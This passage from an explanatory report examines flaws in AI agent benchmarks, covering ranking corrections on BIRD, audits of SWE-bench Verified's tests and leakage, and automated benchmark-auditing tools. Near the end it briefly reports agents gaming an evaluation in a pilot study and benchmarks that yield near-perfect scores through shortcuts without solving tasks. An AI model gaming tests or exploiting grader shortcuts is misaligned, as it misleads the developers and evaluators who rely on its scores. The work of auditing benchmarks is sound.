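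Twelve of the 16 agents scored higher after the corrections. The changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 19. The agent CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%, whereas the formula with e = 11.65% would have lowered its score to about 59%. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of an agent's failures into passes and 8.0 of its passes into failures. About 24 verdicts changed per agent, far fewer than the 41 questions with a wrong reference query.

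The rankings changed because the errors hurt some agents and helped others. For example, if a database has a row for every purchase, a query for the number of customers who bought something needs the keyword DISTINCT to count each customer once. The annotators left it out of several reference queries. CHESS included it and failed five questions as a result. Jin, Choi and colleagues report in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, the shorter paper behind Kang's talk, that another agent, OpenSearch-SQL, left out DISTINCT, as the annotators had, on four of those five questions and passed them.

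After the corrections, CHESS moved from 7th to joint 1st. Contextual-SQL fell from 1st to 7th, and OpenSearch-SQL from 2nd to 11th. Agents moved five places on average and nine at most. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Before the corrections, the ranking on the 100-question sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample's size doesn't explain most of the reshuffling.

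Still, 16 agents are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the two rankings could be unrelated or fairly similar. Some of the changes in ranking may also be noise. The listed changes for CHESS on corrected questions add up to a gain of 22 points, but its score rose by 19, so it must have lost at least three passes on uncorrected questions, perhaps because it answered differently the second time. Noise of this size is too small to account for a 19-point gain, but it could easily change the order of agents with similar scores.

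The number of places an agent moves in the ranking also depends on how many agents are compared. The shorter paper compared only five, and none moved more than three places. Kang and Zhu worked on the ABC audit, the SWE-bench study and both text-to-SQL papers, so these results don't independently confirm each other.

### When is a flawed benchmark broken?

How much a flaw matters depends on how people use the score. A company choosing between the top two agents on the original BIRD sample might have picked OpenSearch-SQL, which scored 69% on the corrected questions. CHESS, which ranked 7th on the original sample, scored 81%. On SWE-bench Verified, the corrections by Yu and colleagues changed 11 ranks but moved the scores so little that a company choosing by the old ranking would have lost almost no performance.

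"Broken" is therefore a fair description of BIRD's leaderboard as a guide to choosing an agent, and of τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent can score 38% by doing nothing. On the audit's evidence, the word is too strong for SWE-bench Verified, although small score differences between agents on that benchmark mean little.

The Substack post about the text-to-SQL study, which has the same title as the paper, is more measured. It advises readers to verify the data and inspect the failures rather than trust scores blindly. A first pass can be cheap. The AI reviewer cost an average of $0.44 per BIRD question, or about $220 for all of Mini-Dev, not counting the experts' time to check its reports.

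## Does a checklist catch the flaws that matter?

SWE-bench Verified is a good test of the checklist, because it did well in the audit and other teams have since studied it closely. It passed all ten task items, missed one of its two outcome items, and had small measured errors in its scores. In 2026, three teams reported much larger problems. One found tests that reject correct fixes, and the other two found that many fixes that pass the tests aren't good enough.

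### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the solutions in training.

To check the tests, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks (27.6%). It chose these tasks because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

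In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details of the developers' fix. One task is to add support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with differently named functions fails. In another 26, the tests check for behavior that the description doesn't mention. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The other seven have miscellaneous problems.

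*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a study of how to judge automatic bug fixes, points out that the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed. The audit does show that at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set, are flawed. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI's choice of tasks also made it unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models usually pass those.

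OpenAI tested for leakage by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID to do both. OpenAI had first noticed signs of leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One task requires a parameter that isn't explicitly specified in the description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points leakage adds to a score.

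### Tests that accept wrong fixes

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error. Boxi Yu also led UTBoost, the earlier project that added tests to SWE-bench, but Kang and Zhu did not co-write the new paper.

The SWE-ABS system uses GPT-5 to write extra tests in two stages. In the first, the model writes tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run. In the second, it writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests, then writes new tests to catch those that still pass. The system also loosens tests that depend on details of the reference patch, so that they don't reject correct alternatives.

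The team ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Agents lost 14.56 points on average, compared with 0.70 points when the team ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. The team inspected the new tests by hand, found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference patch, and corrected them. Excluding these tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 (15.2%) and the average loss to 11.22 points. Yu, Cao and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes, this is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. It doesn't show how many correct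 patches the final tests still reject.

Even the paper's opening example is debatable. The task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Patches from 25 agents skip this step, and they pass the original test, which uses only text passwords, but fail a new one that uses other types, such as whole numbers. The task description, at least as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention other types, so OpenAI's reviewers might have said that the new test checks for something the task didn't require.

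METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used human reviewers instead of extra tests. For a study published in March 2026, it recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. They weren't told who or what had written the patches. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the acceptance rates for the AI patches by dividing them by 0.68.

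After the adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24.2 points below the SWE-bench scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers wouldn't accept roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Only some of these rejections reveal grading mistakes. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. An untidy patch that works isn't a false pass, because SWE-bench only tests whether the code works. The agents also had one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise after feedback.

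METR found much less evidence of false fails than OpenAI did. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. But with a sample this small, the true share of tasks with false fails could be as high as about 19%. METR also counted a failed patch as valid only if a maintainer would accept it, so a working but untidy patch wouldn't qualify. OpenAI had looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where false fails are most likely.

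### Can the tests be too lenient and too strict?

These findings pull in opposite directions, but they can all be true. Tests for one task may miss an important bug, while tests for another insist on a name that doesn't matter. If each quantity is a percentage of all the tasks, then

correct score = measured score − false passes + false fails

The top agent in the SWE-ABS study scored 78.8%, including 16.6 points from false passes. Suppose this agent also wrote correct fixes for all 82 of the flawed tasks that OpenAI found, and every fix was marked as a fail. These false fails would come to 16.4 points, so the correct score would be 78.6%, almost the same as the measured score. This is an extreme case and not an estimate, since the two studies didn't check the same patches. But it shows that a score can be about right even when a third of the pass/fail verdicts are wrong.

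Fixing only one kind of error can also make a score less accurate. If half of those 82 failures were graded wrongly, the correct score would be 70.4%, and the score from the stricter tests alone would be off by about as much as the original score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends checking graders against valid alternative solutions and reporting how often they reject correct work.

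### What the checklist missed

The checklist did find a weakness in SWE-bench Verified's tests, because the benchmark failed the item on measuring test quality. However, tests that run more of the code might not have helped much on their own. When Yu, Cao and colleagues tried each stage separately, their first generated tests exposed weaknesses in 190 tasks. Aiming tests at code that hadn't been run raised this to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

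The checklist didn't catch the tests in SWE-bench Verified that are too strict. The benchmark passed the items on verified tests, correct ground truth and solvable tasks, and OpenAI had paid developers to check the tasks. An oracle solver wouldn't have found these flaws either, because the reference patch passes its own tests. The people who wrote that patch knew things that the task description leaves out, so the tests can be nearly impossible to pass for someone who has only read the description.

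An assessor can often answer a checklist item by finding out whether the developers carried out a check, but that doesn't show how many bad tasks the check missed. The checklist includes leakage only as one of its 13 reporting items, so leakage doesn't affect the task score. But an agent that remembers the fix undermines task validity just as much as one that copies it from the disk.

### Checking every task

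AI models can now look for these flaws one task at a time. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. For each task, the model reads the instructions, environment and grading code, and reports problems with evidence and a suggested fix. It can also read records of agents attempting the task.

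The team ran the tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks and 14.1% for coding benchmarks. Many of the 168 benchmarks don't test agents, so the overall figure isn't directly comparable with the checklist's results.

The tool makes mistakes, but human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly with 91%. For 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 92% and 96%. The tool had independently flagged the diagram and SymPy tasks that OpenAI used as examples. Terminal-Bench 2, which measures how well agents work at a command line, provided a harder test. Its maintainers had proposed their own repairs, which Wang and colleagues broke down into 21 issues. The tool identified 14 exactly and another three in part.

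Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the graders for many of these tasks rejected correct work, but also if the tool tended to flag tasks because they were hard, especially when it could see agents failing them. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test as evidence against the second explanation. Still, removing a task doesn't show how agents would have done on a repaired version.

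BenchGuard, a similar tool, checks whether a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment agree. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 12 flaws in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and that the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. One task's instructions call for chemical structures, but its grader looks for drug names. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark before its release.

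On 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark, BenchGuard found 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%) that experts had corrected. That result combines the findings of five AI models, and the best single model found 13 (54.2%). The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, so experts still had to sort the real problems from the rest. The whole run cost less than $15.

The checklist is still useful alongside the tools. Tu and colleagues leave websites, computer use, interactive tools and repairs to whole software projects for future work, so their work doesn't yet cover τ-bench, WebArena, OSWorld or SWE-bench. The checklist is also good at finding flaws that affect many tasks at once, such as KernelBench's narrow test inputs. An agent that does nothing can expose τ-bench's problem without any AI reviewer. Wang and colleagues call the checklist the most directly related earlier work,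 but point out that experts have to apply it by hand.

OpenAI has since combined both kinds of review on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had recommended in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It used an automated filter to pick out 286 of the 731 public tasks, then had AI agents and engineers examine them. The review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdraws the recommendation.

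This second audit found errors in both directions. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, OpenAI's engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem. In conference slides, Yu, Cao and colleagues report weak tests in 97 of 150 sampled tasks (64.7%). But they count a task if their new tests reject even one patch that had previously passed, whereas the engineers judged whether the task was broken.

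### Shortcuts that no agent has used yet

In April 2026, Berkeley researchers obtained near-perfect scores on eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. The audit had found some of these benchmarks free of vulnerabilities. A pass on the checklist's security items therefore means only that the assessors didn't find a shortcut.

If a benchmark has a shortcut but an agent doesn't use it, that agent's score is still sound. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks, including AutoLab. They checked whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether it changed the score.

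Shao and colleagues argue that a stronger agent can find a shortcut that earlier agents missed, and that replacing the tasks may leave the shortcut in place. They recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents or grader change. They found no misleading scores in five of their sets of runs, but by their own argument this doesn't guarantee that the next model's scores will be sound.

A benchmark should be marked down for a known shortcut even if no agent has used it yet. Developers use the same benchmarks to compare one generation of models with the next, and the comparison fails if only the newer model finds the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues were therefore right to mark SWE-Lancer down for its editable tests without needing an agent to exploit them first. It would be unreasonable, though, to demand proof that a benchmark has no shortcuts at all, since nobody can list everything that a future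 agent might try.

### Who uses the checklist?

In October 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues used the checklist to assess their own benchmark, AGENT4SCI, in *Automating ML for Science*. Agents get 12 hours to improve on the best published models for 20 scientific machine learning benchmarks. An appendix covers all three parts of the checklist, but not all 43 items. For task validity, the team reports that agents work in isolated environments and can't see the final test data. For outcome validity, it reports that a separate agent calculates the scores and another checks each run for cheating. The team also lists what it published, including the code, the data and the variation between runs.

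The main gap acknowledged in the appendix is the lack of a human baseline, one of the checklist's reporting items. The best agent improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, but readers can't tell whether a human researcher with the same time and computers would have done better.

The appendix shows that the checklist helps organise a self-assessment. It is weaker evidence that the checklist influenced the design, because the paper attributes the safeguards to a pilot study in which agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks.

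Repairs of the audited benchmarks are also hard to link to the checklist. In 2025, OSWorld's developers released OSWorld-Verified, which Wang and colleagues cite as a curated and more reliable subset. Its release in the same year as the audit doesn't show that the audit prompted it. The checklist did lead to repairs in CVE-Bench, but some of the same people developed both.
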